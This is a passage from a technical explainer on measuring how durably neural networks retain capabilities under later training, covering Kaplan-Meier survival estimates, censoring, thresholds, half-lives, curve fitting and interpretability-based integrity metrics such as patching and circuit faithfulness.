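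*Censoring* occurs when observation of a unit ends before any loss, so the tester knows only that any loss would come later. The unforgettable images are censored because the network might have forgotten some of them if training had continued.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for handling censored units in 1958. At each time $t_i$ when at least one unit loses the capability, let $n_i$ be the number of units *at risk*, meaning still intact and under observation just before, and let $d_i$ be the number that lose it. The estimated share surviving beyond time $t$ is

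$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Each factor is the share of the units at risk that came through that moment intact.

A hypothetical test has ten runs, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. One run loses the capability at step 100, two at step 200 and one at step 400. Two runs still have the capability at step 300, when they stop because the tester has run out of computing time. The other four still have it when the test ends at step 500.

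| Step | At risk | Losses | Stopped intact | Factor | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.56 |

The two stopped runs count towards the number at risk until step 300 and then drop out. This is equivalent to assuming that they would have survived at the same rate as the five runs that continued. Four of those five survived, so each stopped run counts as 0.8 of a survivor. Adding these 1.6 to the four runs seen intact at the end gives 5.6 survivors out of ten.

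Two simpler calculations give different answers. Counting the stopped runs as survivors gives 6/10, or 0.60, which is too high because it assumes they would have survived 200 steps they never went through. Leaving them out gives 4/8, or 0.50, which is too low because it ignores the 300 steps they did survive. Leaving them out would also put the *median survival time*, the point at which half the units have lost the capability, at step 400. The Kaplan-Meier curve never falls to 0.5, so the tester can say only that the median is more than 500 steps. With so few runs, even the 0.56 estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.81.

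### Steps as a clock

Training steps are easy to count, but a step can change the model far more at one learning rate than at another. *FOREVER* (2026) criticises earlier work on replay timing for treating equal numbers of steps as equal amounts of change, and proposes a clock based on parameter updates instead.

Correcting for the learning rate is harder than it looks, because different kinds of loss respond to it differently. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only some of those expansions, typically half. The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. For a long time afterwards, though, they could still interpret a deleted expansion in their input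 and predict what came next. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more steps. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the times to the two losses scaled as

$$t_{\text{producing}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta} \qquad t_{\text{interpreting}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss to random drift of the weights, which builds up from noise in the updates.

Suppose a model loses the ability to produce at 1,000 steps and the ability to interpret at 100,000 steps (invented numbers). Doubling the learning rate should bring these losses forward to 500 and 25,000 steps. If a tester plots both experiments against learning rate multiplied by steps, the curves for producing will line up, but the ability to interpret will seem to disappear at half the horizontal-axis value in the experiment with the higher rate.

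At the same learning rate, rules that produced pairs of neighbouring tokens also disappeared from the output first, and rules that governed whole sequences disappeared last. With three expansions kept per symbol, the scaling Luo and colleagues found implies that rules at the fourth level last about five times as long as those at the first. A single curve for the whole grammar would hide this order. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between loss of behaviour and loss of internal representations in a model that learned two languages and then trained on one. However, the scaling rules come from the artificial grammar and may not hold elsewhere.

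The distance the weights have moved is also a poor substitute for measuring the capability. *Evolution strategies* are a training method that makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that after 500 iterations this method had moved a model's weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They attributed the model's losses on an older task to this distance. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that three models generally kept their performance on five held-out tasks despite large movements. When the models had 32 attempts at each held-out problem and needed one success, they solved slightly more problems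 on average than before. The safest comparison is between runs with the same learning-rate schedule and batch size, plotted against steps.

### Where to put the threshold

An absolute threshold is the same score for every run, while a relative threshold is a fraction of each run's score at the handoff. In Sheikh's base-7 multiplication experiment, the choice between them determines which model counts as having lost the capability.

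| Definition of loss | Drilled model (37.9% to 26.6%) | Once-trained model (66.3% to 50.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the handoff score | Lost (70% left) | Intact (77% left) |
| Down by more than 12 points | Intact (down 11.3) | Lost (down 15.5) |
| Below 50% accuracy | Never had it | Intact, barely |

An absolute threshold suits a company that needs a minimum level of performance. A relative threshold is better for comparing the durability of a capability across models that started at different levels, if the scores are corrected for guessing. It becomes unreliable when the starting score is low. A run that begins at 60% on a two-choice test is only 10 points above chance. If the capability counts as lost once half of that margin is gone, the threshold is 55%, and measurement noise could easily push an unchanged model's score below it.

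The more often a model is tested, the more likely noise is to produce such a false loss. One remedy is to count a loss only when the next checkpoint also scores low, and to date it from the first low score. Drawing the curve at two or three thresholds also helps. If one model lasts longer than another at all of them, the choice of threshold isn't responsible for the difference.

### How often to test

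In the ten-run example, a loss recorded at step 200 may have happened at any time after step 100. Statisticians call this *interval censoring*, because the tester knows only the interval in which the loss occurred. If the tester had checked the same runs every 250 steps, the curve would have stayed at 1.00 until step 250, then dropped to 0.70, and reached 0.56 at step 500. The final value is the same, but the estimate at step 200 would be 1.00 instead of 0.70. A comparison between two models tested on different schedules therefore favours the one tested less often.

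The tester can show the uncertainty by drawing two curves, one that dates each loss at the last good checkpoint and one that dates it at the first bad one. The true curve for these runs lies between them if no capability disappears and returns. Checkpoints should be closest together at the start, when losses can be fastest. When Sheikh's drilled model went through instruction training at the lower learning rate, most of the drop happened by update 20.

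Widely spaced checks can also miss a loss if the capability returns before the next check. Testing every image after every update was impractical for Toneva and colleagues, so they tested each image only when it came up in training. They note that this gives a lower bound on the number of forgetting events.

### Runs that stop or collapse

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is sound only if the runs that stop early would have been as likely to lose the capability as those that continue. That is plausible when runs stop because the computing budget runs out. But stopping runs because their scores are falling removes the ones most likely to lose the capability, which makes the curve too high.

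In the ten-run example, if both stopped runs would have lost the capability soon after step 300, survival at step 500 would be 0.40 and the median would be just past step 300. If both would have kept it, survival at step 500 would be 0.60. The tester can't tell from the data which is right, so they should report this range whenever the reason for stopping may be related to the capability. A better plan is to fix the stopping rule in advance and let failing runs continue.

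Automatic stopping rules can also give some models longer to fail than others. On the retinal scans, one of Daga and Ramu's classifiers trained for 39 to 50 epochs and the other for 17 to 22. In the shorter runs, 76.2% of the images had no forgetting event after the classifier first learned them, against 56.5% in the longer runs. To test whether the shorter runs had left less time to forget, Daga and Ramu cut every run to 17 epochs. The shares hardly changed, at 76.5% and 57.1%, so run length explained almost none of the gap.

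Sometimes a run ends because the whole model breaks down, for example when it starts to produce gibberish. The model then fails every test, including the test of the capability. This is a *competing event* because it prevents us from observing whether the run would have lost this particular capability. Agree items and tests of unrelated abilities help to identify such breakdowns.

*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tested whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. It measured safety as the error rate on questions about dangerous biology, so a higher rate counted as safer. A version of Llama 3 with a defence called TAR had an average error rate of 91.7% over the fine-tuning, but its average accuracy on general tests was only 14.4%. Guessing on four-option questions would give an error rate of 75%, so the model was probably often failing to give a valid answer.

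How to treat a collapse depends on what the tester wants to know. If the two runs that stopped at step 300 had collapsed, a tester who needs a working model would count six of the ten runs as failures. A tester studying the capability itself would report 40% lost, 20% collapsed and 40% intact. Treating the collapses as censored in the Kaplan-Meier formula puts the loss at 44%. This estimates how many runs would have lost the capability if none had collapsed, and it requires the doubtful assumption that the collapsed runs were otherwise typical.

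To estimate the actual share of losses when some runs are also censored, the tester adds up

$$I(t) = \sum_{t_i \le t} \hat{S}_{\text{all}}(t_{i-1})\,\frac{d_i}{n_i}$$

where $d_i$ counts only losses of the capability, and $\hat{S}_{\text{all}}(t_{i-1})$ is the share of runs that had neither lost it nor collapsed just before $t_i$. In the example this is $1 \times \tfrac{1}{10} + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{9} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.40$.

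A breakdown may also come from the software around the model. *SEAGym* (2026) describes an agent that could rewrite its own supporting software and introduced a fault that affected many tasks at once. The agent succeeded at 1 of the 20 tasks in its current batch, then at 10 of 20 after the fault was gone. The paper does not class this as ordinary forgetting. A tester who sees many unrelated skills fail at the same checkpoint should check the test software before recording any losses.

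### Capabilities that disappear and return

A Kaplan-Meier curve never rises. If the loss event is the first failure, a run that fails at step 200 and recovers by step 300 still counts as lost from step 200 onward.

This can make a capability look far more fragile than it is. Suppose a model answers a set of items correctly at the handoff. At each later check, an item that was right at the previous check has a 5% chance of being wrong, and one that was wrong has a 50% chance of being right. After 40 checks, the survival curve will have fallen to 13%, the share of items that have never failed, but the retention curve will be at about 91%, the share that are right at that check.

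These probabilities are close to what Daga and Ramu measured for images that their classifiers forgot at least once. The chance of forgetting a currently correct image was 2.0% to 5.1% per epoch, and the chance of relearning a forgotten one was 47% to 70%. But the images were still in the training data, so the classifiers could keep relearning them. Recovery is probably slower when later training contains nothing like the old items.

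Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, used a stricter definition of when an item counts as lost. They trained a network on half of a dataset until it got every item right, then trained it on the other half alone. The *second-split forgetting time* of an item from the first half is the epoch at which the network starts getting it wrong and continues to do so for the rest of training. If the network gets an item wrong at epoch 3, right at epochs 4 to 6, and wrong from epoch 7 onwards, the forgetting time is 7.

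When Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels, the network soon forgot most of the mislabelled images but never forgot a large share of the others. Forgetting time separated the two groups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measures taken from the first stage of training scored between 0.58 and 0.90. In other experiments, networks forgot images from rare groups slowly. A curve that pools groups forgotten at different rates describes none of them well, so a tester who suspects such a difference should draw a separate curve for each group.

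Under the stricter definition, an item that the model gets wrong only at the last epoch counts as permanently forgotten, even though the model might have got it right again after one more epoch. To avoid this, a tester can count a loss only if it lasts for a fixed number of further checkpoints, and mark losses too close to the end of the run to check as unconfirmed.

A dispute about evolution strategies depends partly on this distinction. Abdi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tracked its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Its Countdown score levelled off after about 200 iterations, but its HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best value during training. They called this catastrophic forgetting.

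In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a larger Qwen model and argued that the losses are temporary drift. In the run they plotted, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8% over the first 300 iterations and returned to its original level by the end. If a 5% drop counts as a loss, this run would be recorded as lost on a curve of first losses but as surviving on a curve of lasting losses.

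But the recovery was not typical. Over three runs, HellaSwag accuracy was 8.2 points lower on average at the end, with a spread of 9.0 points between runs. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, was down by 6.5 points, with a spread of only 2.6. The experiment therefore shows only that a lost score can return without any training on the old task.

Schweighofer and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk through changes to the weights that make little difference to the new task. In a model they take from earlier work, the expected squared distance from the starting weights is

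$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T - \theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $T$ the number of iterations, $d$ the number of weights and $N$ the number of copies tried per iteration. Halving the step size means that the walk needs four times as many iterations to cover the same distance, which matches the slower of Luo and colleagues' two timescales. More copies should mean less drift, and when the number rose from 30 to 256, the average change on HellaSwag went from −8.2 points to +0.1. If the drift is random, whether a run has recovered by the last checkpoint is partly luck.

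When lost capabilities return, the tester should draw one curve for first losses and another for lasting losses, and report the share of units intact at each checkpoint. If the two curves are far apart, most losses are temporary.

### Half-lives

The half-life summarizes a curve by the time it takes to fall by half. On a survival curve, this is the median survival time, and on a retention curve, it is the time the average score takes to halve. These half-lives can differ widely. If every run drops to 60% of its starting score, the retention curve has not reached its half-life, but a survival curve with a threshold of 75% has fallen to zero.

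In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a half-life to compare ways of preventing forgetting. They taught a language model 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another, and tested it on all the earlier sets after each new one. Their *memory half-life* is the number of later sets after which average accuracy on a set first falls below half its level just after the model learned that set.

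| Questions | Plain fine-tuning | Best single method | Best combination | Best combination, in new question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 1 set | 4 sets | 19 sets | 1,900 |
| Invented facts | 1 set | 6 sets | 32 sets | 3,200 |
| Real questions | 2 sets | 11 sets | 44 sets | 2,200 |

All the best combinations replayed practice texts that the model itself had generated, and merged the adapter into the main weights after each set. The improvement is large whichever unit is used to measure further training, but the ranking of the datasets depends on the unit. The real questions have the longest half-life in sets, at 44, but their sets contained only 50 pairs each, while the others contained 100. The invented facts lasted longest when further training is counted in new pairs, as in the last column.

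The half-life leaves out everything after the halfway point. All the curves were still falling, and after the hundredth set the best combinations retained 23.2%, 41.8% and 54.8% on average across all the sets. The later parts of the curves are also based on less data. Only the first ten sets had at least 90 others after them, so the estimate for that age depends heavily on those ten. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on the same questions used in training, so these half-lives are for memorised answers and do not show how long a rule would last on new items.

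### Fitting a formula to the curve

If units lose the capability at a constant rate $\beta$ per step, survival follows an exponential curve, $S(t) = e^{-\beta t}$, and the half-life is $\ln 2 / \beta$. The tester can estimate $\beta$ by dividing the number of losses by the total number of steps for which the units were intact and under observation. In the ten-run example, this is 4/3,500, so the half-life is about 606 steps. No run was observed for that long, so this figure depends on the assumption that the rate stays constant.

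With a *power law*, forgetting slows down over time, and each halving takes longer than the one before. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, compared the two shapes on a network that had learned a series of yes/no questions about images, such as whether they contained a red object. They trained copies of it on one new question alone and tracked its accuracy $a$ on the old ones. Since guessing gives 50%, they converted accuracy to memory strength $m$ with $a = 0.5 + 0.5m$, and fitted

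$$m = \alpha e^{-\beta t} \qquad \text{or} \qquad m = \alpha(1 + \gamma t)^{-\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial strength and $\gamma$ sets the timescale of the power law. They fitted both to the first half of each curve and used them to predict the second half. The power law fitted the first half much better, with a mean squared error of 0.0045 against 0.0198. But the exponential predicted the second half better, with an error of 0.0192 against 0.0232, and Davidson and Mozer adopted it. The margin was narrow, since the exponential did better in only 24 of the 45 situations they compared. Their more useful finding may be that the decay rate fell the more often the network had practised a question.

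The result suggests caution about choosing a formula by how well it fits the data already collected, particularly for predicting survival after the last checkpoint. A flattening curve is also weak evidence that the surviving memories have grown stronger. Suppose that half the facts are fragile, with a 50% chance of loss in every 100 steps, and the rest are permanent. Survival falls from 100% to 75% after 100 steps, 62.5% after 200 and 56.3% after 300. The curve flattens because most of the fragile facts have already been lost, even though no fact has become safer.

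Fitting a curve to each item separately can also make the fits look better than they are, as Daga and Ramu found in their own data. Between 54.6% and 76.6% of the records, depending on the classifier and dataset, had no forgetting event after the image was first learned. An exponential with a decay rate of zero matches such a record exactly. Scoring these records as perfect fits gave average $R^2$ values of 0.52 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than using the item's own average. When Daga and Ramu kept only the items with at least one forgetting event, the values fell to between −0.08 and 0.00, so the higher averages came mostly from images that were never forgotten.

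A power law did no better, because the model typically recovered the images it had forgotten. At most 0.8% of the images showed the steady loss without recovery that a decay curve describes. A decay rate fitted to a single item may therefore have little meaning, although the average curve can still be smooth because many irregular records can average out to one.

### The area under the curve

The area under a survival curve up to a fixed time is the average time for which a unit stays intact within that period. For the ten-run example it is

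$$100 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.9 + 200 \times 0.7 + 100 \times 0.56 = 386 \text{ steps}$$

so a run keeps the capability for an average of 386 of the first 500 steps. Unlike the median, this number exists even when most of the units survive, and it doesn't depend on a fitted formula.

Dahlgren and Muhamed measure the area under a curve because comparing only the first and last scores can't distinguish a safeguard that fails at step 50 from one that lasts until step 400. At each checkpoint they multiply safety by general capability, and they take the area under the curve of the product. A model therefore can't score well by being safe at one time and capable at another, and the collapsed Llama model came last of the eleven they tested. However, they tested only every 100 steps, so they couldn't distinguish a failure at step 50 from one at step 90.

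The area under the curve doesn't show when runs lost the capability. Ten runs that all lost it at step 386 would have the same area as the ten in the example, but none would survive to step 500. The area also depends on when the tester stops, because a longer test adds more area for a model whose losses level off than for one whose runs keep losing the capability. Areas are comparable only if they cover the same period, and readers need the curve and the number of units still at risk at each checkpoint to interpret them properly.

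## Measuring the mechanism inside the model

A survival curve drawn from test scores stays flat when a network replaces its method with another that passes the same items. To notice the replacement, the tester has to look inside the network. An integrity metric does this in four steps:

1. At the handoff, identify the mechanism that produces the right answers.
2. Choose a number that describes the mechanism, and fix everything it depends on, such as the inputs, the components and the formula.
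3. Compute the same number at each later checkpoint.
4. Intervene on the mechanism at those checkpoints, for example by switching it off, to test whether it still causes the answers.

The fourth step is necessary because a network can retain a mechanism it no longer uses. For example, the adding network might still compute the carry while its answers come from a memorised table.

The first step is usually the hardest and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes its scope and standards as still evolving.

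### Progress measures

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave an unusually complete account of one mechanism. They trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After the network had grokked, they worked out its algorithm from its weights and activations.

The algorithm treats numbers as angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of the angles $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, and combines them with identities such as

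$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

For each possible answer $c$, it then computes a score, called a logit, which is approximately

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer, so the waves add up. For other values of $c$ they partly cancel. The network used only five *key frequencies*.

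A Fourier transform rewrites the logits as a sum of waves, which lets the tester separate the waves at the key frequencies from everything else. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures on this basis:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the rule's waves at the key frequencies and a constant remain, with everything else set to zero. A low value means that the rule's circuit can do the task alone.
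- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. A low value means that the network can answer those pairs without the circuit. Memorised answers should survive the removal because they are spread over many frequencies.

In the finished network, keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits had slightly hurt performance. Nanda and colleagues also deleted the ten directions in the hidden layer that feed the five frequencies into the output. The loss rose from about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

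Both measures changed long before test performance did.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorising | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: forming the circuit | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000: removing memorised answers | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A tester can also use these measures to check whether a capability persists. If a network that has grokked goes back to memorising, as in ungrokking, restricted loss should rise and excluded loss should fall while training accuracy stays perfect.

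However, the same pattern would appear if the network kept the algorithm but moved it to new frequencies, because the old frequencies alone would no longer give the answers and removing them would do little harm. Accuracy on held-out pairs distinguishes the two cases. Nanda and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, to measure how unevenly strength is distributed over the frequencies. It doesn't depend on which frequencies dominate, so it should stay high if the network only changes them.

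### When the mechanism is still changing

Accuracy can reach its maximum before the mechanism has settled. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction in Grokking*, Truong (2026) trained small transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with 32 random seeds for each task. Truong characterized each network's circuit by the strength of every frequency in the vectors that represent the input numbers. After test accuracy jumped, these strengths kept moving towards their final values. Half of the remaining change took a median of 350 steps, and 90% took 1,250 to 1,850.

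If the tester starts the later training as soon as accuracy levels off, some of this settling will look like an effect of that training. The tester can measure the settling by continuing to train a copy of the model on the original data and applying the same integrity metric to it. Only changes beyond those in the copy are evidence that the new data altered the mechanism.

No two of the 32 networks for either task ended with the same fingerprint, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 counting as a match. The average similarity was only 0.18 to 0.20. The tester therefore has to identify the key frequencies in the network they want to track, because another run will probably have used different ones. The networks may still have shared an algorithm, since adding waves at different frequencies can give the same sums.

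Truong's multiplication experiments also show that a badly chosen metric can miss a complete change in mechanism. Multiplication modulo 59 becomes addition when each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. The waves therefore appear only when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms. Two artificial circuits with different frequencies had a similarity of 0.9998 when the numbers were in ordinary order, but 0.0000 when they were ordered by discrete logarithm. Before using a metric, a tester should check that it distinguishes between mechanisms known to differ.

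### Structural scores

Most mechanisms in language models have no known formula, but some components have a recognisable pattern of activity. An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. At each position, it divides its attention among that position and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Sue Brown" and later "Sue" again, the head at the second "Sue" gives most of its attention to "Brown", which helps the model predict "Brown" next.

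In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) detected such heads with a standard test. They drew $T = 50$ random tokens, repeated the sequence once, and recorded every head's attention in the second half. If $A_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$, counting positions from zero, then its induction score is

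$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=T}^{2T-2} A_{i,\,i-T+1}$$

Position $i-T+1$ holds the token that followed the current token when it appeared earlier. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01. Because the tokens are random, the model can't get the pattern from ordinary language.

The scores of individual heads are safer to track than a count of induction heads. Li and colleagues set the cut-off partly by where each model's ranked scores level off, so a small change in the scores can change how many heads qualify. They counted 15 induction heads in Llama-2-7B after training it on one question-answering dataset and 61 after training it on another. A tester who had listed the heads at the handoff could check whether those heads had really changed.

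Even a stable score shows only where a head directs its attention, not whether the model's answers depend on that head. Li and colleagues compared the induction heads in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, with the heads that appeared causally important for each task. Their overlap score is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For sentiment classification of film reviews, the score was 1.96%, which works out to 2 of the 24 induction heads. With 80 heads counted as important, about 13 would overlap by chance. For conversational questions, 19 of the 24 induction heads were on both lists, but about 18 would be by chance, because 109 heads counted as important.

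This isn't evidence against the induction score as a measure of copying, because judging a film review requires little copying. But the tester needs to check separately whether the head affects the tracked capability, by changing the head's output and seeing whether the answers change.

### Ablation and patching

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution to see what the model does without it. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero. But the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that component in training, so the model's answers may get worse just because that input is unfamiliar.

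*Patching* avoids much of this problem by replacing a component's output with its output from another prompt. Suppose the tester thinks a component of the adding network signals a carry. They run the network on 23 + 45, which needs no carry, and save the component's output. Then they run the network on 27 + 45 and insert the saved output. If only this component signals the carry, the answer should change from 72 to 62. If the answer stays at 72, the component may not signal the carry, or another part of the network may also signal it.

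The same method works on connections between components. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) describes the input to a component $r$ as

$$x_r = \sum_w \left[z_{wr}\,a_w + (1-z_{wr})\,\tilde{a}_w\right]$$

where $a_w$ is the output of an earlier component $w$ on the original prompt, and $\tilde{a}_w$ is its output on a matched prompt with a different right answer. Setting $z_{wr}$ to 1 leaves the connection alone, and setting it to 0 patches it.

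Patching thousands of connections one by one is slow. Li and colleagues therefore estimated each connection's importance from a gradient:

$$S = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla L \cdot \Delta a\right]\right|$$

Here $\Delta a$ is the difference in activation between the original and altered prompts, $\nabla L$ is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. Because this is only an approximation, it was checked by patching the 400 highest-ranked connections, which lowered performance by 79% to 86% across twelve combinations of model and task. Patching 400 random connections also lowered performance, by 44% to 67%. Without this control, a tester could mistake general disruption for proof that they had found the mechanism.

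Li and colleagues used these estimates to test whether the parts of a model that change most are also the parts its answers depend on. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. For each layer, they compared attention before and after fine-tuning and added up the importance of the top-ranked connections in the fine-tuned model. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. Internal representations changed most in the last layers.

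A large change in activations is therefore poor evidence that training has damaged a particular mechanism, and a small change within that mechanism could matter more. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one task usually did more harm to a dissimilar task when the two shared more of their important connections. Freezing the shared parts and training only the rest of the model recovered some of the lost performance, which is better evidence than the correlation alone that the shared parts were responsible. A persistence test could therefore check how much of the old capability's circuit the new task uses.

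### The denominator of circuit faithfulness

Patching everything outside a circuit shows how much of the capability the circuit can produce alone. Let $F(M)$ be the score of the whole model $M$ on a set of items, and let $F(C|M)$ be its score when only the circuit $C$ works normally. *Faithfulness* is

$$\frac{F(C|M)}{F(M)}$$

A value near 1 means the circuit alone does about as well as the whole model. The ratio can stay near 1 even when the model loses the capability, because the denominator falls along with the numerator.

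| | Handoff | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model's score | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Circuit's score | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Circuit's score divided by the model's current score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Circuit's score divided by the model's handoff score | 0.95 | 0.42 |

The model has lost more than half of its ability, but faithfulness has stayed at 0.95. The circuit still accounts for nearly everything the model can do, which is now much less. To measure retention, the tester should keep the handoff score in the denominator:

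$$\frac{F(C|M_t)}{F(M_0)}$$

where $M_0$ is the model at the handoff and $M_t$ is the model at checkpoint $t$.

The scores need the same correction for guessing as in a behavioural test. If each item had four options, guessing would score 0.25, and the last figure in the table would be $(0.40 - 0.25)/(0.95 - 0.25)$, or 0.21.

The tester should also patch the circuit while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A circuit might score 0.90 by itself even though the model scores 0.93 without it, because other parts of the model can produce the same answers. High faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient, and a large drop in the model's score when the circuit is patched shows that the model needs it. The most informative report gives the scores of the whole model, the circuit alone and the model without the circuit at every checkpoint.

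### Circuits under supervised and reinforcement learning

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, which found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a circuit than supervised fine-tuning, also illustrates the limits of faithfulness. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. To find circuits, they made pairs of chemistry questions that differed in, for example, the molecule or the order of the answers. They then used an algorithm to search for a small set of attention heads whose outputs, when copied from one question to the other, would change the answer accordingly.

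They ran a new search in each model. The chance figures in the table are the overlap we would expect if the later circuit had the same number of heads, chosen at random.

| Model | Share of all heads in its circuit | Overlap with the base circuit | Overlap by chance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6% | | | 1.02 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 46.0% | 52% | 46% | 1.04 |
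| After further reinforcement learning | 51.4% | 68% | 51% | 1.12 |

Faithfulness was slightly above 1 in all three models, meaning that each circuit did slightly better alone than the whole model. Each ratio shows only that the search found a good circuit for that model, so the ratios did not reveal that about half of the base circuit's heads were missing from the circuit found after supervised fine-tuning. To test whether the base circuit still worked, the experimenters would have had to run its 297 heads in the later models.

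Much of the overlap would also be expected by chance, since each circuit contained about half of all the heads. The overlap was only 6 points above chance after supervised fine-tuning and 17 points above after further reinforcement learning. That difference favours reinforcement learning, but it doesn't compare the two methods from the same starting point, because reinforcement learning began from the fine-tuned model. It may have restored some of the old circuit. In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, the share of base heads still in the circuit rose from 69.8% after the first epoch of reinforcement learning to 72.5% after the second, while under supervised fine-tuning it fell from 63.5% to 59.0%.

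The experimenters looked for circuits that answer science questions, the subject of the later training, but they tested forgetting on common sense, factual accuracy, following instructions and code. The experiment therefore links forgetting in those areas to changes in circuits that may have had little to do with them. A more direct test would find a circuit for one of the old abilities before the later training and track it afterwards. The experimenters acknowledge that they studied only one model and only its attention heads, leaving out the feed-forward layers, which process information within each position.

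They also found that the changes from training were not concentrated in the heads that mattered most in the base model. The correlation between a head's importance and how much its role changed was −0.125 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.022 for reinforcement learning, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

### Distance between the weights

Finding a circuit takes work, so it is tempting to measure something simpler, such as how far the weights have moved since the handoff:

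$$d_t = \lVert \theta_t - \theta_0 \rVert$$

Calculating how far a model's weights have moved during training requires only two of its checkpoints. Sanati and colleagues trace a long tradition of equating forgetting with this movement. *RAFT* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning on specialised data, still cites a smaller distance as evidence of less forgetting. The method moved a small language model's weights by an average of 0.0458 relative to their original size, compared with 0.0524 for ordinary fine-tuning. The model also retained its general abilities better than it did with ordinary fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that distance alone would have predicted that result.

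The trouble is that the loss is much more sensitive to movement in some directions than in others. Near the handoff, where training has made the gradient on the old capability small, a move of $\delta_i$ along each direction $i$ raises the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_A \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\delta_i^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises in that direction. The squared distance is just $\sum_i \delta_i^2$, without the curvatures. Moving by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.00005 if the curvature is 0.01. Some movements do no harm at all. Exchanging two hidden units along with all their connections changes many weights but leaves every output the same.

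*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports this mismatch in practice. Models whose weights had moved similar distances during training on narrow tasks could still differ widely in their broader abilities. The paper calls this a "drift paradox" and attributes it to the directions of the updates. Among models that performed equally well on the training task, those whose weights had moved in directions of low curvature kept more of their broad abilities.

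Truong gave a more controlled example using pairs of partly trained networks, A and B. When Truong rescaled A's weights to the overall size of B's, A still learned its own circuit in all 20 pairs. When A's weights kept their size but took B's direction, A learned B's circuit in all 20. A random direction at the same angle from A's original direction as B's led to neither circuit. The angle between the old and new weights, like the distance between them, therefore didn't determine which circuit the network learned.

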